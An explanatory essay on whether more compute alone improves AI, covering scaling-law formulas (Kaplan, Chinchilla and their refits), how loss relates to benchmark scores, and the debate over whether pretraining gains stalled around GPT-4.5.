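# Is more compute enough? Scaling, new paradigms and the choice of AI research methods

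## What does it mean to say that compute alone improves AI?

Modern AI systems learn from a very large body of examples. Computer chips work through the examples and gradually adjust the system's internal numbers so that it gives better answers. Researchers call the total amount of calculation *compute*. For more than a decade, developers have kept raising the compute behind their largest models, and the models have become far more capable. Over the same years, researchers also improved their methods and gathered more data, so this progress doesn't show that compute alone was responsible. People in the field disagree about how much adding compute would achieve if nothing else changed, and they often mean different things by the question.

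A short exchange from 2025 under the essay *The Problem* shows how this happens. The essay is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, and Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) posted it to the web forum LessWrong on 5 August. It argues in part that AI will not stall at the human level. According to MIRI, evolution could enlarge the human brain only so far, because a larger brain needs a wider birth canal, which gets in the way of walking upright. A developer who wants to give an AI ten times the computing power sometimes needs only to connect ten times as many GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI calculation). MIRI concedes that this is not always trivial, but thinks it is easier than widening the birth canal.

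A LessWrong user, Fergus Argyll, quoted the sentence about GPUs and answered: "Which no one does anymore because it doesn't work..."

Another participant then explained that the sentence meant only that adding compute has at some time been that simple. It did not mean that the field is now waiting for the next tenfold increase in training compute, and the participant didn't think it was. The participant added that any new paradigm is likely to leave some room for returns from scaling a single variable, and that some engineers, "maybe many", choose approaches by how easily they scale. The participant wrote as if they had worked on the essay, and contributors did answer comments in that thread. But one contributor warned that the others would disagree in places, so the reply is best read as one person's view, not MIRI's.

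MIRI's sentence is about how easily a developer can add hardware, while Argyll's answer is about how much the added hardware helps. Both could be right, since hardware can be easy to add and still do little good.

### The basic terms

Compute is a total, like the person-hours that go into building a house. Ten builders working for thirty days put in as much as a hundred working for three. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying 3.2 by 1.5 on a pocket calculator. For a training run the sum is simple:

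compute = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of running

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that engineers achieve in practice. A thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Ten thousand such chips perform ten times as much over the same period only if utilisation stays at 40%. If it falls to 30%, they perform 7.5 times as much.

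The phrase "just connecting" GPUs understates the practical difficulties at the largest scale, though MIRI's comparison with the birth canal still holds. SemiAnalysis' *100,000 H100 Clusters*, an analysis of data centres built around one type of Nvidia GPU, puts the servers for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs at more than $4 billion. Electricity costs much less, about $124 million a year, but the site needs over 150 megawatts of capacity. A developer must find all that power in one place, because the chips generally have to sit together to exchange data quickly. Once the cluster is running, frequent failures make high utilisation hard to reach.

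A language model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are adjusted during training to improve its output. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are often shorter than a word. For example, "unhelpful" might become "un" and "helpful". N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens used in training.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much as a phone keyboard suggests the next word. Loss measures how bad the predictions are. For each token it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The lower that probability, the higher the loss: a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The model's loss is the average over many tokens. Part of it is irreducible, because no model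 can reliably predict which of two equally natural words a writer chose.

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes after pretraining. The model tries tasks and receives rewards, such as a point for each correct answer in mathematics, and training adjusts its parameters to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers use RL to make reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Those chains use inference compute, the compute that a trained model uses each time it produces an answer. More inference compute may well improve a model's answers without further training, just as a student may do better with an hour for an exam question instead of a minute.

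Finally, a paradigm is a general way of turning compute into capability, such as pretraining on text or RL on reasoning. Adding compute within a paradigm is like pedaling harder on a bicycle instead of switching to a car. The cyclist goes faster, but only up to what a bicycle allows.

### Three claims in one reply

The reply to Argyll runs together three claims that need quite different evidence.

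The most modest version of the claim is that scaling one variable within a paradigm has at some time paid off. One clean case would establish it. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, describes an obvious candidate. OpenAI and Microsoft bet that a massive supercomputer and a massive model would bring a large leap in quality. Microsoft spent billions on the machine, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Lockwood thinks this was perhaps the first time that scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's quality from its inputs, had visibly held up.

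GPT-4 isn't a clean test of whether compute alone improves AI, because a commercial model differs from the one before it in many ways at once. Lockwood's own description of scaling laws mentions data as well as GPUs. A proper test would be to train a series of models by one recipe, changing only their size and the amount of training, and measure each of them. Even a perfect result would apply only to the range the researchers tested. Someone could accept it and still doubt that the next tenfold increase in compute is worth the money, which is roughly the view of the person who replied to Argyll.

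The claim that *any* new paradigm is likely to bring room to scale is much bolder. A fair historical test would start from a list of methods as they looked when they were new, including those that later failed, and check how far developers managed to raise each method's main input and what they got for it. Looking only at methods now called paradigms would make the claim true almost by definition, because people tend to reserve that word for methods that scaled. A method that gave a small improvement and then stopped responding to compute is remembered, if at all, as a trick that didn't work.

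There is "room" only if a developer can increase the input further, which depends on money, chips and data, and the increase would improve the system. Both conditions may hold early in a paradigm. Later, a developer may have plenty of chips but gain little from using them, or may have a method that would still improve with more input but be unable to afford that input.

The claim also concerns only what happens if a new paradigm arrives, and gives no reason to expect one. A participant in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, a forum discussion with the Oxford philosopher about his essays on AI and compute, wrote that pretraining, RL and inference each have their own dynamics. Nobody knows, the participant added, whether new ideas will revive one of them or create something else to scale. In a comment on MIRI's essay, another person thought the crucial unknown was how many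 more innovations as significant as the transformer (the neural-network design behind today's language models) stand between current systems and superhuman AI. The commenter found a guess of "0 to 2" from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, reasonable, but admitted to having almost no basis for a different number, so this is weak support for a forecast.

The remaining claim is that some engineers, perhaps many, favour approaches that scale easily because they are cheap to test and highly effective. Training curves can't settle a claim about people, but interviews, surveys and records of which experiments laboratories funded or dropped would help. The reply to Argyll included none of these. Engineers might well prefer scalable methods and be wrong about how effective those methods are, so the preference and its justification need to be checked separately.

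If engineers do choose this way, the methods that receive enough money and attention to become paradigms will be the ones that looked scalable at the start. The historical record would then show new paradigms arriving with room to scale, even if most new ideas have very little.

### What "alone" can mean

Taken strictly, "compute alone" means using more compute with the same method and the same data. The developer trains a larger model on the same text, or trains on that text more times. At some point the model has learned what it can from the text, like a student who keeps studying one textbook. Nobody in the exchange under MIRI's essay was clearly defending this strict version.

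More often, people mean that the method stays the same while everything else grows along with compute, as when a student gets more hours and more books. Lockwood's description of what a scaling law requires, "enough GPUs and data", fits this meaning, as does most talk of scaling up pretraining. "Alone" is an odd word here because the claim assumes that somebody finds the extra text and keeps a hundred thousand chips running. Progress can therefore stop for lack of data even when compute is plentiful.

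People also make this claim more loosely, about periods when both compute and methods changed. Someone who plots the best model of each year and sees steady improvement may attribute all of it to scaling. Compute certainly contributed, but the later models were trained in ways that nobody was using when the earlier ones were built, so one cannot tell from the chart how much of the improvement came from compute.

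Once these are distinguished, Argyll and the person who answered him hardly disagreed on the point they appeared to be arguing about. In earlier comments on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, Argyll had asked whether anyone would carry out a training run a hundred times larger. He considered OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a disappointment, doubted that investors would put up the $100 billion, and would have bet against a model on that scale before 2027. So he doubted the next enlargement of a familiar method, including its data and engineering, and much of his doubt was about finance. The person who answered him did not think the field was waiting on that enlargement either. By writing "anymore", Argyll also granted that people once did scale in this way, which is all that the reply said MIRI's sentence meant.

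The construction of large clusters does not by itself refute Argyll, because a cluster's size does not reveal the size of the largest pretraining run on it. SemiAnalysis describes OpenAI and Microsoft, xAI and Meta racing to build clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs. This may look like what "no one does anymore", but a company can use a large cluster for RL, for thousands of small experiments or for answering customers' questions.

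Forecasts are ambiguous in the same way. One commenter under MIRI's essay pointed out that some forecasters include past jumps in the overall trend, and so assume further paradigm shifts without naming any. More bearish forecasters discount those jumps. One person can therefore predict continued progress while another, looking at the same history, says that scaling is running out, without the two contradicting each other.

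Progress within one paradigm often follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then levelling off. A questioner in the *Scaling Series* thread asked whether a straight-line rise in capabilities is evidence that developers have found a new S-curve and stacked it on the old one. It may be, but several S-curves in succession can look like one straight line, so it is hard to tell from outside whether progress came from scaling one method or from adding new ones. A new curve would show that compute alone was not enough if "compute alone" means scaling a fixed method, but it would count as another success for scaling if the phrase means the trend over years.

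Clarifying the terms does not settle every disagreement. Before the question about S-curves, someone had remarked that scaling would be a substantially smaller deal in future, "maybe half as big", and distinguished this from a prediction that progress would run at half speed. The reply to the question was that a bit of slowdown should be expected that year, though not necessarily much. Someone who expects new paradigms to keep arriving on time may dispute both claims, however the terms are defined.

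### What counts as an improvement

A "major capability gain" can mean a lower loss, a higher score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), or success at longer tasks. The same change to a model can shift these three measures by very different amounts.

Suppose, as an idealisation, that one wrong step ruins a task and that errors are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability *q* completes a task of *n* steps with probability *q*^*n*. The longest task it completes half the time has ln 0.5 / ln *q* steps.

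| Errors per step | Score on ten-step questions | Task length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | about 7 steps |
| 5% | 60% | about 14 steps |
| 1% | 90% | about 69 steps |
| 0.5% | 95% | about 138 steps |

If a test consists of ten-step tasks, any wrong step fails the task, and errors are independent, then halving the error rate per step from 10% to 5% adds 25 points to the test score. Halving it from 1% to 0.5% adds only five, because the score is already close to the maximum. The length of task the system can manage roughly doubles both times. Someone who tracks the test score will therefore report that progress has slowed, while someone who tracks task length will see no slowdown. These figures illustrate the mechanism and do not describe any actual model, since real errors are not independent and a capable system can notice a mistake and go back.

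A model's loss and its ability to solve hard problems can improve separately. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens in ordinary text have nothing to do with solving a hard problem. A model may lower its loss by getting better at predicting names, punctuation and stock phrases, yet score no higher in mathematics. RL rewards correct answers, so it may make a model much better at mathematics without making it any better at predicting ordinary web text.

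Measuring AI progress by task length also has problems. The best-known measure is the "time horizon" from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's paper, corrects a common misreading of it in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*. The time horizon is the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, not how long the AI can work independently, and the AI usually finishes much faster than a person would. The error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and Kwa says they are worse for recent models. A model with a measured horizon of four hours might have a true horizon of two or eight, so a doubling from one model to the next can be hard to distinguish from noise.

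Longer-term trends are more reliable. Kwa estimates that time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper. But that growth is measured across successive models, and their developers could change the method, data and compute together, whereas researchers can measure loss on a series of models trained with a single recipe.

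## How much does ten times the compute buy if the method stays the same?

Researchers have run a cleaner test than GPT-4 by training dozens or hundreds of smaller models at a time and fitting formulas to their losses. In a corrected version of the best-known formula, ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, the part above the irreducible minimum, if the developer divides the extra compute between a larger model and more text. A developer who uses it all for a larger model gets somewhat less from the first tenfold increase and much less from later ones.

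### What a training run costs

Two numbers nearly determine the compute of a training run: the parameters N and the training tokens D. For each token, the model multiplies by nearly every parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes about 2N FLOP. Training must then work backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and that takes about twice as much calculation, 4N. One token therefore costs about 6N FLOP, and the whole run costs

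C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this shortcut, which leaves out some smaller computations. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared it with a detailed count of operations for six models and found differences of at most 10%.

Their own model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so training it took about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A thousand of the chips described earlier, at 40% utilisation, would need 17 days.

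Because C is a product of parameters and tokens, an experiment with ten times the compute could use ten times the parameters, ten times the tokens, or increases in both that multiply to ten.

### What the loss depends on

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that loss followed a power law, which means that each doubling of an input changes the loss by the same percentage. With plenty of text, doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by 5%, whether the model grew from one million to two million or from half a billion to a billion. Loss followed similar laws for the amount of text and compute, and some of the trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range.

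Under such a law, taken literally, the loss would keep falling towards zero. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their data, but they knew the loss must eventually level off. They estimated that their laws would start to contradict one another at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, and warned that these figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

Hoffmann and colleagues put the limit into the formula:

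L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, which cannot represent every pattern in language however long it trains. The third is the penalty for limited training. The researchers fit the five constants E, A, B, α and β to the losses they measured.

In the formula, adding parameters shrinks only the second term, and adding text shrinks only the third. A bigger model therefore doesn't make up for too little text, just as a bigger notebook doesn't make up for a course that was too short.

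### Why the advice of 2020 and 2022 differed

Both teams wanted to know how a developer with a fixed compute budget should divide it between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and MT-NLG had 530 billion, yet all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

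Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and estimated the best division of compute between model size and training text in three ways. First, they trained models of various sizes for four lengths of time each and noted which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Then they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and took the size at the bottom of the resulting U-shaped loss curve. Finally, they fitted the formula above to all the results. The best size grew as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46 respectively, so size and text should grow about equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 for ten times the compute.

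Chinchilla was the test of this. It used about the same compute as Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. Part of the gain may be due to a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different way of cutting text into tokens. Since the gain required no more compute, one can also count it as an improvement in method.

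Why had the 2020 advice been so different? Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, and the 2020 team had used one schedule for runs of every length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this by first reproducing the 2020 result and then changing one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs. These are their exponents on one of two datasets:

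| Set-up | Best model size grows as |
|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 set-up | C^0.84 |
| Also count the compute of the model's last layer | C^0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup | C^0.60 |
| Also fit the fall in learning rate to each run | C^0.57 |
| Drop that fall, but tune the optimiser for each model size | C^0.50 |

The first row is higher than the published 0.73 because the 2020 team had partly corrected that figure for an unsuitable batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments. Their uncorrected figure was 0.88.

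Fitting the learning rate to each run made little difference, so the 2022 explanation was mostly wrong. The warmup, the opening period when the learning rate rises from zero, mattered more. In 2020 it was the same length for every model, and for small models it lasted about as long as their entire best training run. Small models had to train on extra text to get past it, so they appeared to need a lot of text, and the need for text appeared to grow only slowly with scale.

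*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) uses a different method from Porian and colleagues but also ends up close to the equal division of 2022. The 2020 team did not count the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers and make up a negligible part of a large model but a big part of a small one. When Pearce and Song took the 2022 formula, simulated models as small as those of 2020 and left out the same parameters, the best model size grew as C^0.74 to C^0.78. They put less weight on the optimiser than Porian and colleagues do, though their own training experiments used only models with under five million parameters.

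In both accounts, the errors were largest for the smallest models, which skewed the fitted trend. Extrapolating that trend over a large increase in compute magnifies the error. When compute grows a thousandfold, the 2020 rule makes the model 155 times larger and the equal division makes it 32 times larger, so a developer who follows the 2020 rule ends up with a model about five times too large for the compute budget.

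At Chinchilla's scale, the equal division comes to about 20 tokens per parameter. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper were ambiguous by up to 15%, redid the calculations under three readings, and got about 20 each time. But this ratio is best only for a developer who wants the lowest loss from a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers now often train a small model on far more text than this ratio implies, because a small model is cheaper to run once it has users.

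### Ten times Chinchilla

The constants published in 2022 also needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues from the research group Epoch AI (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) recovered 240 data points from a chart in the 2022 paper by reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The 2022 formula fitted these points badly.

Part of the trouble was that the paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. The formula raises a very large number to this power, so for a typical dataset the rounding inflates the data term by about 13%. The fitting program had also stopped before it found the best constants, as Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed. Its error bars were so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs, but the team had fewer than 500.

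The refitted formula of Besiroglu and colleagues is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.081 and the data term is 0.075. The reducible loss is their sum, 0.157, and the total loss is 1.974. The table shows the results of using ten times the compute in three different ways, followed by the result for an infinitely large model trained on the original text. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

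| | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Reducible loss | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.157 | |
| 10× on parameters | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.037 | 0.075 | 0.112 | 29% |
| 10× on tokens | 70 billion | 14 trillion | 0.081 | 0.032 | 0.114 | 27% |
| 10× on both equally | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 0.104 | 34% |
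| Unlimited parameters | no limit | 1.4 trillion | 0 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 52% |

For a single tenfold increase in compute, putting everything into parameters gives up only five percentage points compared with the equal split. The two penalties are about the same size at the start, so shrinking either one helps a lot.

The difference grows when the developer repeats the step. A second tenfold increase in parameters alone removes 18% of what is left, and a third removes 10%, because the data term makes up more and more of the remainder. When parameters and data grow equally, every tenfold increase in compute removes about 34%. The last row shows the limit of increasing parameters alone. A model of infinite size trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would still have a loss of 1.892. A developer who increases both size and text can reach that loss with about sixty times Chinchilla's compute.

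If "compute alone" strictly means that the text stays the same, the developer is in the second row and moving toward the last. The steady 34% applies only under the looser meaning, in which someone supplies more text. That text must be new, because the 2022 team fitted its formula to models that trained on less than one full pass of their data. The formula doesn't cover a model that trains on the same pages ten times.

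These percentages depend a good deal on the refit. With the 2022 constants, the same three tenfold increases remove 20%, 30% and 30%, so text looks clearly more valuable than size. Those constants also imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicts with the 2022 team's other two methods. The refit gives about 20, which is a good reason to prefer it, but it also has wide error bars. The standard error of the irreducible loss is 0.03, about a fifth of Chinchilla's whole reducible loss. Even the example's starting point is an extrapolation, because the largest models used to fit the formula had about 16 billion parameters and none trained on more than about 500 billion tokens.

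The shape of the formula may be slightly wrong as well. It assumes that extra parameters help equally whether the model has much text or little. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta on two large collections of training runs and found that it isn't so. Increasing size and text together lowers the loss more than the separate terms allow. They therefore raise the sum of the two terms to a power *k*:

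L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^*k* + E

With *k* = 1, this is the 2022 formula. Letting *k* vary cut the average error for models larger than those in the fit from 1.48% to 0.47% of the loss in one collection, and from 0.83% to 0.39% in the other. These errors matter because the best tenfold increase in the table lowers Chinchilla's total loss by only 2.7%, so an error of 1.5% would be more than half of the effect. The table probably also understates the advantage of balanced growth. The new formula still has a floor, because with unlimited parameters and fixed text the loss remains (B/D^β)^*k* above the irreducible loss.

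### Why the next step costs a multiple

If a developer always divides compute optimally, the loss in the two-term formula depends only on compute, C. Pearce and Song show that the reducible loss is then proportional to C^−γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β). With the refitted constants, γ is about 0.178.

If the developer multiplies compute by *m*, the reducible loss changes by a factor of *m*^−0.178, whether the starting point is a university's experiment or the largest run in the world. Setting that factor to one half gives *m* = 2^(1/0.178), or roughly 49. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes about 49 times the compute, and halving it again takes another factor of 49, or about 2,400 times the original amount. If the first run cost $10 million and the price of compute stayed the same, the second would cost about $490 million and the third about $24 billion.

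Each tenfold increase in compute, if divided well between model size and training data, removes the same proportion of the reducible loss, so the absolute gains shrink. The first tenfold increase lowers Chinchilla's loss by 0.053. Lowering it by another 0.053 takes a further increase of more than fiftyfold. A third reduction of that size is impossible, because less than 0.053 of reducible loss would remain.

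Kaplan and colleagues report a much smaller exponent, about 0.05. It describes the total loss, including the irreducible part, so it isn't directly comparable with 0.178. It implies that ten times the compute lowers the total loss by about 11%. That reduction would bring Chinchilla's loss down to 1.76, below the refitted floor of 1.82. The simple power law worked well for small models because most of their loss was still reducible.

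### From loss to test scores

A fall in loss from 1.974 to 1.921 means little to anyone who wants to use the model. The average probability (geometric mean) that the model gives to the token that actually came next rises from 13.9% to 14.6%. A perfect predictor would reach only 16.2%, so the gain closes a fair part of the remaining gap, but we can't tell from it whether the model can now debug a program or pass a law exam.

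Gopher and Chinchilla give a rough idea of how a reduction in loss translates into benchmark scores. Under the refitted formula, Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 14% lower than Gopher's, and its average MMLU score was 7.6 points higher. The difference varied a lot by subject. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, the same in two and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

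Averages over many tokens or many tasks tend to change smoothly, because a jump on one task has little effect on the average. A score on a single task often follows an S-curve, which flattens as it approaches 100%. Steady improvement can produce that shape in the earlier simplified model, where errors are independent and one wrong step ruins a task. As an example, we can assume that tasks have 30 steps and that each tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate per step.

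| Compute | Errors per step | Tasks solved | −ln of the share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 20% | 0.1% | 6.7 |
| 10× | 10% | 4% | 3.2 |
| 100× | 5% | 21% | 1.5 |
| 1,000× | 2.5% | 47% | 0.76 |
| 10,000× | 1.25% | 69% | 0.38 |
| 100,000× | 0.6% | 83% | 0.19 |

On a test of a hundred such tasks, the first model would most likely score zero. Someone who saw only that score and the fourth model's 47% might conclude that a new ability had suddenly appeared.

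Researchers disagree about how to interpret such jumps. Some think they show that large models acquire abilities nobody could have predicted from small ones. Others think that much of the suddenness comes from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure, such as errors per step, would have shown steady progress. The second explanation is correct for the jump in the table. The jump still matters to users, because a program with one wrong line may not run at all, but a finer measure might make it possible to predict.

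That chance depends on errors falling steadily, and they may not. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that a smooth loss could conceal qualitative changes, just as you can't tell from smooth economic growth which inventions produced it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that performance on some tasks improves steadily with scale, while on others it levels off or gets worse. Fitted S-curves predicted models' accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 3.56 percentage points. A neural network trained on the histories of earlier models, and given the loss on individual tokens instead of only the average, reduced that error to 1.99 points. So a plain S-curve is a decent first guess, but the average loss leaves out information that would improve it.

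Other recent results are more favorable to simple formulas. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits benchmark accuracy directly to training compute, without using the loss, and describes the results as predictable. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds a second input, the amount of relevant text supplied with the question, and its fits carried over to models spanning three orders of magnitude in training compute.

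Such forecasts work only over a limited range of compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested this by backtesting, which means using models trained with less compute to predict the known score of a model trained with more. It measured the error in the negative logarithm of the pass rate, shown in the last column of the table above. That quantity roughly halves at each step, while the score itself follows an S-curve. On the benchmark tested, forecasts were useful when the smaller models came within about a factor of a hundred of the target's compute. When they didn't, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. A tenfold step is well inside that range, so a developer who has already trained a good series of models by one recipe can often forecast the next one reasonably well.

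Benchmark scores are much harder to predict from compute when the training recipe is unknown. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), models trained with similar amounts of compute can score very differently on the same benchmark, partly because developers choose different data and designs. The paper therefore estimates the score a developer can realistically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute after all later training. This is probably the more useful number for someone planning a run, but the later training is part of the method, and a developer can improve it without using more pretraining compute.

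## Did larger pretraining runs stop paying off?

A developer can forecast how well its next model will perform from a series of smaller ones, but outsiders see only what companies release. From late 2024, many outsiders concluded that larger pretraining runs had stopped yielding worthwhile gains. OpenAI's flagship models did stop getting bigger for a time, most likely because RL offered a cheaper way to improve them. By late 2026, OpenAI was again reporting large gains from pretraining. Outsiders can't tell how much of those gains came from compute alone, because OpenAI reported them without saying how much compute each model used.

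### Why it looked like a stall

tmychow writes in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* that every model OpenAI released in the two years after GPT-4 was smaller. GPT-4.5, released on 27 February 2025, broke that pattern, using about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. The launch video showed only small improvements over GPT-4o, OpenAI's mainstream model, and lower scores than o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost a fiftieth as much. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, for *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believed OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Within two months, OpenAI announced it would withdraw the model.

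GPT-4.5 was also very expensive to use. According to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, it cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. Lockwood, who worked on Microsoft's training clusters at the time, infers from the fifteenfold difference in input price that one copy of GPT-4.5 needed about 120 GPUs, compared with eight for GPT-4o. This is a rough guess because it assumes that OpenAI took the same profit margin on both models.

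GPT-5 was released in August 2025. Each earlier whole-numbered GPT had used around a hundred times the training compute of the one before, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. That comparison covers only the final training run. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

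Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, claimed that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on the GPT-4o base model (the model produced by pretraining). If so, OpenAI improved its flagship models for 18 months without a new base. The claim comes from analysts, not OpenAI, though losses published later fit it fairly well. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in October 2025 that the scaling of pretraining had stalled, and that the most important trend in modern AI had ended.

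### Four explanations

A stall of this kind could have several causes, and they lead to different forecasts.

Beyond some size, the loss may no longer have fallen as the scaling law predicts. If so, adding more chips to pretraining would be wasteful, and the next giant model would disappoint too. Lockwood takes roughly this view.

Another possible explanation is that the scaling law held, but the gain wasn't worth ten times the cost. If so, large runs would return when chips became cheaper or customers would pay more for a better model.

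Good training text may have run short, so that larger models gained less and less. In that case, only new text or a way to learn more from existing text would help.

Finally, developers may have found something better to do with the same compute. Pretraining would then wait until the alternative became expensive as well.

Telling whether the scaling law failed or the gains it predicted were too small for the money requires comparing GPT-4.5 with the law's prediction. tmychow made this comparison using eight text-only Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months of 2024. Assuming that Meta's methods barely changed in that time, tmychow related the models' benchmark scores to their pretraining compute and extended the trend to GPT-4.5, which scored on or above it. This is decent evidence that the law did not fail, but eight models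 from another company are a small basis for comparison. One reader also objected that post-training had improved between generations and may have focused more on the benchmarks, which would raise scores even if pretraining contributed nothing.

Base-model losses avoid that objection, and OpenAI published some in late 2026. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki puts GPT-4's loss at about 0.91. OpenAI measured this on a fixed sample of its own code, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as held out from training. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He gave GPT-4.5's loss as 0.876, according to IT之家's Chinese technology news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

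The loss fell by about 0.034 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. A later OpenAI model reached about 0.76, so at least 0.15 of GPT-4's loss was reducible, and GPT-4.5 removed at most about a quarter of that reducible loss. The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts that a tenfold increase in compute, divided well between model size and training data, would remove a third. At face value, GPT-4.5 did somewhat worse than predicted. But the formula describes models trained and tested on other text, and the later model may have reached 0.76 through better training data that GPT-4.5 never had. Methods also improved in the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which could account for part of the fall.

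In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi mentions that OpenAI changed how it cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. The newer scheme has a larger vocabulary and so tends to pack the same text into fewer tokens, each harder to predict. Without a correction, the newer models would look worse than they are.

Scaling laws still work in smaller runs, where researchers publish their predictions. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, describes a team that announced a predicted loss of 2.252 before training a model with 129 billion parameters, and then achieved a lower loss. But tmychow estimates that GPT-4's pretraining used 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 250 times as much, so this result can't show what happens in the largest runs.

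There is little direct evidence on whether companies ran short of text. Epoch AI mentions limited high-quality data as a possible obstacle to later growth, not as the reason for GPT-5's size. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. So at least one company could still find more text, but it gained little from using it. Some observers blame weaker methods. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University said that xAI "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result".

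The case that developers found a cheaper way to improve models is much stronger. Before reasoning models, they typically used about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on all later training. In Epoch AI's example, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training. Tripling the pretraining budget would cost another $400 million. Tripling the budget for later training would cost only another $4 million, and Epoch AI thinks that with the new reasoning methods this helped at least as much. It estimates that these methods could match earlier performance with a tenth of the pretraining, but calls the number rough and based on limited data.

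Kaplan's figures show the same pattern in finished models. He compared their losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

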